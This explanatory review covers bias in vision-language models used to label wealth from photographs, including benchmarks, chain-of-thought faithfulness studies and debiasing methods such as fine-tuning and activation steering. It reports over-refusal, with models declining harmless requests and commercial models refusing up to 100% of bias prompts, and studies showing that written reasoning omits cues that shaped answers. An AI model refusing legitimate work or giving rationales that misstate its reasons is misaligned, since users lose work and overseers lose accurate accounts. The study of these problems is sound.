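A trend is a comparison between periods or groups, and it can be wrong even when the overall total is right. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two equally large groups wear suits. The model's figure is 40% for one group, because it misclassifies dark winter coats as suits, and 20% for the other, because it misses many women's suits. The overall figure is still 30% and the total variation is zero, but the model has created a false gap of 20 points between the groups. This is differential error, and it can affect a question about visible clothing as easily as one about wealth. If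 the model overstated suits by 10 points in both groups, the comparison would be correct even though both totals were wrong. Researchers comparing groups therefore have to check each group's total separately.

### Letting the model decline

If the study needs actual wealth, the right answer for most photographs is that they don't show it. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models give that answer. Part of the benchmark pairs 378 images with questions about people's traits, such as education, or about decisions, such as who should get a loan. Some images show two people who differ in one feature, such as whether they wear a suit or a hoodie. None of the 378 images contains relevant evidence, so the desired response is to decline.

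Another part of the benchmark has 296 requests that sound alarming but that the picture shows to be harmless, such as requests about violence in a game. The table compares how often selected models declined requests in the two parts.

| Model | Declined unsupported judgements | Declined harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 14B | 51.3% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 50.3% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 38.6% | 36.9% |
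| Qwen3-VL 8B, reasoning version | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.8% | 6.6% |
| Ovis2.5 9B | 4.5% | 10.0% |

InternVL3 14B declined to make unsupported judgements more often than any of the other 15 models, but it still made about half of them. Qwen3-VL 8B had a respectable rate in the first column, but it declined harmless requests almost as often, so whether it declined depended little on whether it had a good reason to. Gemini 3 Pro was much more selective. The comparison is rough because the harmless requests aren't questions about people's traits.

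Gemini 3 Pro declined 48.6% of the questions about decisions but only 27.5% of those about traits, which are closer to a wealth label. The scoring is also generous, because the judge, GPT-5 nano, was told to count a response as declining if it said the question was hard or impossible to answer from the image. A model that wrote "It's impossible to know, but probably the man in the suit" could count as declining, while an annotation program that kept only the final choice would record the guess.

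Models vary widely in how often they choose "unknown" when the prompt lists it among the answers. Melange, a benchmark by Rezaei and colleagues that turned written questions about pairs of people into pictures, always offered that option. With pictures alone, Qwen2.5-VL 72B chose it 85% of the time and LLaVA-OneVision 7B only 7% of the time. Adding a neutral description of the scene, which mentioned neither person, raised the share of "unknown" answers by about 5 percentage points on average. The share rose by 16 points for one model but fell slightly for five others.

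Poor visual recognition doesn't explain the low rates. When Rezaei and colleagues asked seven of the models questions such as "Which person looks wealthier?", the models picked the intended person 86% of the time. LLaVA-OneVision was among the better models at recognising such differences overall. It could recognise who looked richer, but when asked about something else, it didn't treat the question as unanswerable.

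Melange provides less evidence about the direction of wealth bias. Models' guesses matched human stereotypes about three quarters of the time, but that figure excludes socioeconomic status. Rezaei and colleagues didn't assign stereotype labels to that category because appearance isn't a reliable guide to it.

Commercial models can be much more reluctant. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation* used 300 prompts from each of four older bias benchmarks. By manual count, GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%, depending on the benchmark. An annotator therefore can't predict from a developer's general policy on such questions how many photographs will go unlabelled. The wording of a prompt can also make a model less cautious. GPT-5 readily chose between faces in Chen and colleagues' test, where the prompt told it to imitate society's snap judgements.

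### The cost of declining

A model that answered "unknown" to everything would get a perfect score on Melange, because none of the benchmark's questions can be answered from the picture. It would also be useless for annotation. A fair test also needs photographs that show the answer, such as a person beside a legible payslip, to check that the model answers when it can and declines when it can't.

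Partial declining causes a subtler problem. Suppose a model labels 60 of 1,000 people wealthy and 40 not wealthy, and declines to label the other 900. Even if all 100 labels are correct, the share of wealthy people could be anything from

$$\frac{60}{1000} = 6\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{60 + 900}{1000} = 96\%$$

Dropping the 900 and reporting 60% would be a mistake, because the model may have answered mainly when someone wore a very smart suit or very worn clothes. Clothing would then determine who gets into the data, and if one group wears such clothes more often, the groups would have different amounts of missing data.

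The "cannot tell" answers are still useful if the researcher can get better information about some of those people. Egami and colleagues' correction works with any provisional value for a photograph, so the researcher can assign a value such as 0.2 to each photograph the model declined to judge, and sample those photographs more heavily than the rest.

Declining to answer also doesn't remove the association from the model. In the study that counted refusals, no model refused when the prompt included a photograph of a face, presented as the user's own, and asked for a story about an imaginary person. The stories had more mechanics when the photograph showed a man and more nurses when it showed a woman. Even GPT-5, which had one of the lowest gender bias scores of the 20 models, scored 14.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that won't say whether someone is wealthy may still describe a person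 differently if they are wearing a suit.

### Asking for reasoning

There is only weak evidence that a model makes fewer snap judgements if it has to reason first, though the idea seems plausible. Reasoning about someone in a suit, for example, might bring up the fact that doormen and defendants wear suits too, and lead to a "cannot tell" answer. On Yang and colleagues' original misleading images, step-by-step reasoning alone didn't help Llama or Qwen, and GPT-5 followed facial shape more closely than GPT-4o despite being better at reasoning. In the climate study, telling models to think carefully step by step lowered accuracy on most dimensions. With the longest prompts, this instruction helped for climate action and consequences, but the results varied more with the exact wording, and Prasse and colleagues left it out of their final prompts.

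The most favourable results come from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Large Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Demographic Attributes and Prompts*. They used 5,481 photographs of people in 13 occupations and asked whether each person was, for example, a nurse, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as options. In the reasoning version, the model first worked through sub-questions about the image. The researchers measured recall, the share of true cases that a model recognises, and compared it for men and women:

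$$\text{gap} = \text{recall}_{\text{men}} - \text{recall}_{\text{women}}$$

The gap shrank in seven of the nine models and grew in two. For GPT-4o it fell from 10.9 to 7.2 percentage points, while recall rose for both men and women.

However, each question named the person's true occupation, so "yes" was always correct. A model that always answered "yes" would have had perfect recall and no gap. The reasoning did make some models answer "yes" more often. LLaVA-1.6 went from 4,547 "yes" answers to 5,009, and its "unknown" answers fell from 831 to 45. Without questions whose correct answer was "no", the test can't show whether the models became more accurate or just more likely to answer "yes".

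The fall in "unknown" answers may have been an improvement here, since many of these photographs contain real evidence, such as a uniform or tools. The same fall would make answers worse if the question were about wealth and the photograph were a portrait. The reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL showed a similar problem in CSR-Bench, where they declined unsupported judgements far less often than the ordinary versions (12.7% against 38.6% for the 8B model, and 14.6% against 26.7% for the 4B model).

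Liu and colleagues also gave the models written versions of the same cases. The reported differences imply that the ordinary 8B model declined about 52% of these and the reasoning version 47%. For the 4B model, the figures were 43% and 45%. The reasoning versions were therefore about as cautious as the ordinary ones with text, and the large difference appeared only with images. But the two versions were trained differently, so asking an ordinary model to reason may have a different effect.

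Results for text-only models are also mixed. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that reasoning can add to social bias, but that turning it off makes the models perform worse.

### Clothing in the model's stated reasons

In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models (Student Abstract)*, Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026) looked at what models write when they explain a guess. They showed five small open models 420 cropped photographs of faces and asked for each person's occupation. The 32 options included "homemaker" and "criminal" but not "cannot tell", and the prompt told the models to choose "despite the limited context".

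Many of the explanations cited clothing. One model chose "homemaker" for someone in a pink shirt and hat. A turban led one model to choose "criminal", another "homemaker" and a third "farmer". Desai and colleagues consider some uses of clothing reasonable, such as choosing "police officer" because of a uniform. But the models cited the pink shirt and the uniform with similar confidence, though only the uniform is evidence of a job.

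Asking for reasons did not change the overall pattern, and women were still more often labelled homemakers and men more often labelled business owners. The number of "criminal" answers fell from 8 to 5, which could easily be chance.

This result provides little evidence about reasoning before an answer, because the output format required the label before the reasoning. The request for reasons could have influenced the label, but the reasons themselves could not. An annotator who wants reasoning to affect the label has to ask for the reasoning first.

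The explanations can still show that a reason is missing. The same model cited a smile as a reason to call a man an engineer and a woman a homemaker. A smile can't explain why the answers differed, so something the model didn't mention must have affected them. The person's gender is an obvious candidate, although the two photographs differed in other ways too.

### Why a written rationale can mislead

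A model that writes its reasoning before its answer may still leave out what influenced the answer. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) compared models' accuracy when a cue pointed towards the right answer and when it pointed away. They then checked whether the written reasoning gave the cue as a reason.

When the models classified birds as water or land birds, all acknowledged using the background in a substantial share of cases. When they judged whether celebrities were blond, none acknowledged using gender, though many mentioned it. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when it sounds reasonable to rely on it. If so, a model might readily cite a suit as a sign of wealth but leave out the person's race. However, the hair test compared different people, so something other than gender may explain part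 of the difference in accuracy.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a more controlled test. The researchers built about 5,300 test cases from about 3,400 pictures. Each case paired a picture with a copy from which an image editor had removed one object. The researchers measured how much removing the object changed the answer probabilities of eight open models. If the models' explanations reflected what influenced their answers, objects whose removal had a larger effect should have appeared in them more often.

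Objects with larger effects were only slightly more likely to be mentioned. For reasoning written before the answer, the average correlation between the size of an object's effect and a mention of it was 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other. For explanations written after the answer, it was 0.30 and 0.26. Mistakes in editing and in detecting mentions probably lowered all four figures somewhat. The higher correlation for explanations written afterwards is surprising, but it doesn't show that they reveal how the model decided, because a model that has already answered may simply mention the objects that fit its answer.

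Even if a model writes "clothing is not evidence of wealth" in its rationale, the clothing may still have influenced its label. Comparing the model's labels for counterfactual images of the same people in different outfits is a better test of that influence than reading the rationale.

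## Debiasing the model instead of the prompt

Someone who can run a model on their own hardware can change the model as well as the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, steering changes its activations while it runs, and decoding methods change how it picks each word. In published tests, these methods usually reduced race and gender bias more than a fairness instruction did, sometimes with almost no loss of accuracy. But the tests didn't check whether the model still treats a suit as a sign of wealth, and the methods would probably leave that link mostly intact.

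### Fine-tuning and instructions on the same models

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), a study of 22 open models, provides the most direct comparison. The researchers asked the models whether people in photographs had traits, skills or occupations that the pictures don't show, such as being humble or working well under pressure, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as the options. They counted a question as biased if the average probability of "yes" differed significantly between men and women.

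They then tried several corrections on five of the models. Fine-tuning minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = |p(\text{yes}) - 0.5| + |p(\text{no}) - 0.5|$$

which is zero when the model is equally likely to answer "yes" and "no". In one version, they retrained all the layers of the language model. In another, they trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that a user can switch on and off. They also tried prompt tuning, which adds 20 learned vectors to the prompt, and written fairness instructions from Howard and colleagues' study. The table shows the share of questions with a significant gender difference, using questions they hadn't trained on, and the change in scores on two general tests of image understanding.

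| Correction | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 48% | 56% | | |
| Written instruction | 80% | 40% | 41% | −11% | −3% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 56% | 22% | 38% | −10% | −14% |
| Full fine-tuning | 38% | 18% | 29% | −24% | −17% |
| Prompt tuning | 14% | 2% | 15% | −59% | −57% |

LoRA fine-tuning reduced bias much more than the written instructions did on traits and skills, but only slightly more on occupations. Prompt tuning removed most of the measured bias but ruined the models. These results are averages, and individual models differed widely. In InternVL2, fine-tuning halved the bias on traits and nearly eliminated it on skills and occupations, but it increased bias in LLaVA-1.5 13B, which had the least to begin with.

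The training target is strange because the right answer to all these questions is "unsure", yet a model that fully met the target would give all the probability to "yes" and "no". The researchers chose it because the models already rarely gave "unsure" much probability. It would be a poor goal for annotation, since a model that labelled people wealthy or poor at random would show no gender gap but would produce worthless labels.

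### Training on examples that contradict the stereotype

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, argue that a balanced training set isn't enough for a model that already leans one way. Their method gives extra weight to examples that go against the lean. They measure the lean with

$$\text{Skew} = \log\frac{\text{group's share of the people the model labels } c}{\text{group's true share of the people in category } c}$$

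If women make up half of the nurses in a set of images but two thirds of the people the model labels as nurses, the skew for women is log(0.667/0.5), or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. During training, the error on each example is multiplied by $e^{-\text{Skew}}$. An example counts half as much if the model over-represents its group by a factor of two, and twice as much if the model under-represents its group by the same factor. Under-represented examples also appear more often in training.

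Cheng and colleagues trained two sizes of LLaVA, Qwen-VL and Bunny on generated images of people in different occupations, then tested them on real faces. For LLaVA 7B, the skew of the most under-represented group, averaged over occupations, went from −2.88 to −0.86. If skew uses natural logarithms, that group's typical share rose from about 6% to 42% of what it should have been. Ordinary fine-tuning on balanced images raised it to only 17%. None of the four models lost more than about half a percentage point on any of three general benchmarks, and each training session took about 18 GPU-hours.

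Bunny improved much less, from −1.14 to −1.07. More aggressive training brought it to −0.86 but cut its accuracy on questions about text in images from 65% to 41%. So these models kept their general abilities partly because the training was gentle. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning on misleading images had a similar trade-off. Cheng and colleagues compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning and with a method that needs no training, but not with a fairness instruction.

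### Finding a race direction and rotating it away

Steering doesn't require training the model's weights. Sun and colleagues built their method, GGSS, on the photographs by Chen and colleagues in which the face changes but the clothes and background don't. They ran the five racial versions of each person through the model and, for each image, averaged the visual tokens leaving the projector into one vector. Since little else differs between the versions, the differences between their vectors mostly reflect race. Sun and colleagues then used singular value decomposition on 400 such images to find the four directions in which these differences were largest.

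When a new photograph comes in, the program checks how far each visual token points in those directions. If $t$ is the token's position relative to the average and the columns of $V$ are the four directions, the version without the race component is

$$t_{\text{clean}} = t - V V^{\top} t$$

The program rotates the token towards this version without changing its length. It rotates tokens with a larger race component further. The rest of the model then runs as usual. The procedure for gender is the same but uses a different direction.

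The table compares GGSS with a fairness instruction on four models. The salary columns give the Jensen-Shannon divergence between answers for different races, in thousandths. The nurse columns give the difference between how often the model recognised male and female nurses as nurses.

| Model | Salary: original | With instruction | With GGSS | Nurses: original | With instruction | With GGSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
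| Pixtral 12B | 25.75 | 18.88 | 16.85 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 14.65 | 14.29 | 5.10 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.175 |
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 7B | 8.70 | 16.06 | 1.36 | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.025 |
| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B | 26.87 | 9.04 | 8.48 | 0.625 | 0.575 | 0.050 |

GGSS did better than the instruction in every comparison, though barely for Mistral's salary answers. The instruction nearly doubled the divergence in the Vicuna model. Accuracy on MMStar, a general benchmark, stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original for all four models.

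Qwen3-VL's divergence fell by 65%, from 14.65 to 5.10. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap in answers, so the gap itself probably shrank by about 40%. The reported reductions are also somewhat optimistic, because Sun and colleagues chose the steering strength on the same tests they report. When they chose it using half of the people and tested it on the other half, the average reduction across Qwen's three bias tests was 34% to 41%, compared with 60% in the main results. The tests are also small. The nurse figures are all multiples of 0.025, which suggests 40 images per gender.

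At the strength that gave a divergence of 5.10, GGSS did not really preserve the model's perception of race or gender, although Sun and colleagues present it as reducing bias without deleting that perception. Qwen3-VL's accuracy at naming a person's race fell from 80% to 20%, which is what random guessing among five groups would give. A third of that strength kept accuracy at 76% and still lowered the divergence to 6.54, so the weaker setting looks like the better choice for race. Neither setting was a good compromise for gender, because the weaker one hardly changed the nurse gap and the full one cut gender recognition from 97.5% to 42.5%.

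### Learning the change by trial and error

In *DSO*, Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) introduced Direct Steering Optimization, which uses reinforcement learning to find a steering change that directly reduces bias. They show the model a man and a woman with the same occupation and ask, for example, which one is the doctor. If the model mostly picks men as doctors, each choice of a man earns a reward of −1 and each choice of a woman earns +1. The best strategy is then to pick men and women equally often.

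The training adjusts the activations at the model's normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing between its other parts:

$$\hat{h} = h + \lambda\,(a \odot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $a$ and $b$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The user sets the strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 each time the model runs. The method also penalises the total size of the changes, which keeps them few, and limits how far the model's answers can move from the originals. It needed only 600 training examples.

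The bias score is the absolute gap between the rates of stereotypical and counter-stereotypical choices, averaged over occupations. If a model picks the man as the doctor 65% of the time, the gap for doctors is 30 points. The accuracy columns come from pairs of people with different occupations, where one person is the right answer.

| Model | Bias: original | With instruction | Full steering | Accuracy: original | Full steering |
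|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 32.7% | 32.8% | 15.9% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 25.8% | 24.5% | 8.7% | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 26.9% | 27.0% | 10.7% | 92.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26.5% | 27.3% | 15.0% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 30.2% | 39.2% | 23.4% | 94.8% | 88.0% |

The fairness instruction described the model as an unbiased person who does not discriminate. It had no clear effect on four models and made Llama's bias worse. Steering reduced bias in all five, but the loss of accuracy ranged from none for Gemma-3 12B to 16 points for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.2 recovered nearly all of Qwen's accuracy (95.7%) and still lowered its bias to 15.4%. An annotator would have to find such a setting separately for each model.

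### Combining answers to altered versions of the image

Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding makes the model consider how it would answer if the person belonged to another group. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, first trained simple classifiers to find the directions that separate men from women, or one race from another, in the model's visual representations. For a new photograph, the program shifts the representation along such a direction to get an altered version, without editing the image. It runs the language model on both versions and looks for the layer where their predictions for the next word differ most. It then combines the two predictions at that layer:

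$$p = \text{softmax}(w \cdot z + \hat{w} \cdot \hat{z})$$

The vectors $z$ and $\hat{z}$ hold the raw scores for each possible word from the original and altered versions, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The weights $w$ and $\hat{w}$ depend on how uncertain the word prediction is for each version, but in practice they are nearly equal. The program also rules out words that were very unlikely for the original image.

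Suppose a model gives odds of 4 to 1 that a man in a suit is wealthy, and 2 to 1 for the version shifted towards a woman. With equal weights, the combined odds are √(4 × 2), or about 2.8 to 1. A woman in the same suit, whose odds start at 2 to 1 and shift to 4 to 1, gets the same result. This removes the gender gap, but the model still favours "wealthy" for both because both versions include the suit.

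Xiao and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL and InternVL2. In the main test, the models chose between two occupations, such as lawyer or legal secretary, for a person in a generated image. The bias score reflected how much the choice changed with the person's gender. The strongest prompt baseline was an instruction to explain potential biases in the answer options before answering.

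| Model | Bias: original | Explain first | Combined | Accuracy: original | Explain first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.2% | 13.6% | 7.9% | 68.5% | 62.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.7% | 7.4% | 4.1% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 76.0% |
| InternVL2 | 16.2% | 14.2% | 9.1% | 76.1% | 75.7% | 78.8% |

The explanation prompt reduced bias in all three models but lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points in two of them. Another prompt, which asked the model to remove bias from its first answer, increased bias in two of the three. The combined method also reduced racial bias by an average of 48% in a test with real faces, and it lowered accuracy on MMBench by about one point on average.

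Debiasing for gender adds a moderate amount of computation. Generating 128 tokens with LLaVA-1.5 took 7.80 seconds instead of 5.49, or 42% longer. Asking the model to revise its first answer took 10.20 seconds. Debiasing for race would take more computation, because the researchers used four racial groups and the program has to run an altered version for each of the other three.

### Why the suit can still signal wealth

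None of these studies measured the effect of clothing on judgements of wealth. Their corrections target race or gender (and, in Cheng and colleagues' case, age), so success on those tests says little about suits. To see why, suppose a model's score for "wealthy" is

$$\text{score} = w_r\, r + w_s\, s$$

where $r$ is the race component of the image, $s$ is the suit component, and $w_r$ and $w_s$ are how strongly the model relies on each. Steering sets $r$ to zero and leaves $w_s\, s$ as it was. In the example of two equally wealthy groups, where suits alone created a false gap of 24 points, steering would leave the whole gap in place.

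In a real model, the two directions may overlap. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them, removing the race direction leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ of the suit vector's length. That is 95% at a cosine of 0.3, and still 60% at 0.8. GGSS should produce little overlap, because it finds the race directions from images in which the clothes stay the same.

Steering meant to affect gender also seems to change what a model reports about clothes. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 described a female CEO as wearing a brown jacket and a white shirt, but with their correction it described a pink and white outfit. At least one description must have the colour wrong. This is a single example, but annotators who want a record of clothing should check that steering hasn't corrupted it.

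Two of the studies rely on clothing as evidence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' prompt for identifying occupations told the models to decide "based on clothing and environment". That is sensible when a chef's hat helps to identify a chef, but it means the method learned to remove the effect of gender while the model went on using clothes. Cheng and colleagues created about 60,000 images that balance race, gender and age across 18 concepts, including "earning money". The instructions for generating the "earning money" images put everyone in a suit, while those for older people with only a middle-school education specify "simple, worn-out clothing". The images show men and women of every race earning money equally often, but always in suits, so training a model on them could strengthen its tendency to infer wealth from clothing, which an annotator wants to remove.

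Clothing may also explain some of the gender bias that *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* reports. The researchers removed images that revealed a person's job, but a plain suit doesn't identify a specific job and could easily pass that filter.

A researcher could target the suit itself by applying the steering procedure to images of the same people in business and casual clothes, with the same framing and background. The average difference between the two sets of vectors would give a clothing direction to remove. Direct Steering Optimization could also reward the model for choosing people in suits and people in casual clothes equally often when asked who is wealthy, though this would again produce a random choice. Rewarding the answer "cannot tell" would be better. Either approach would also need testing on worn-out clothes, since a direction found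 from suits might not apply to them.

### What is possible through an API

Many annotators use commercial models through an API, which doesn't let them change the numbers inside the model. They therefore can't use GGSS, Direct Steering Optimization or Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding, which all require such changes. They can fine-tune the model only if the company offers it, and usually only with the company's own training objective. In that case, they could include more examples that contradict the stereotype, as in Cheng and colleagues' method, but couldn't reweight errors as that method also requires.

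They can still imitate the decoding method from outside the model by editing each photograph to show the person once in a suit and once in a sweatshirt, then averaging the model's answers. Since everyone appears in the same two outfits, the clothes they originally wore can't affect the result, except through editing errors. This takes at least twice as many model calls, plus the edits, and its accuracy is untested. The averaged answer would still depend on the person's face and surroundings.
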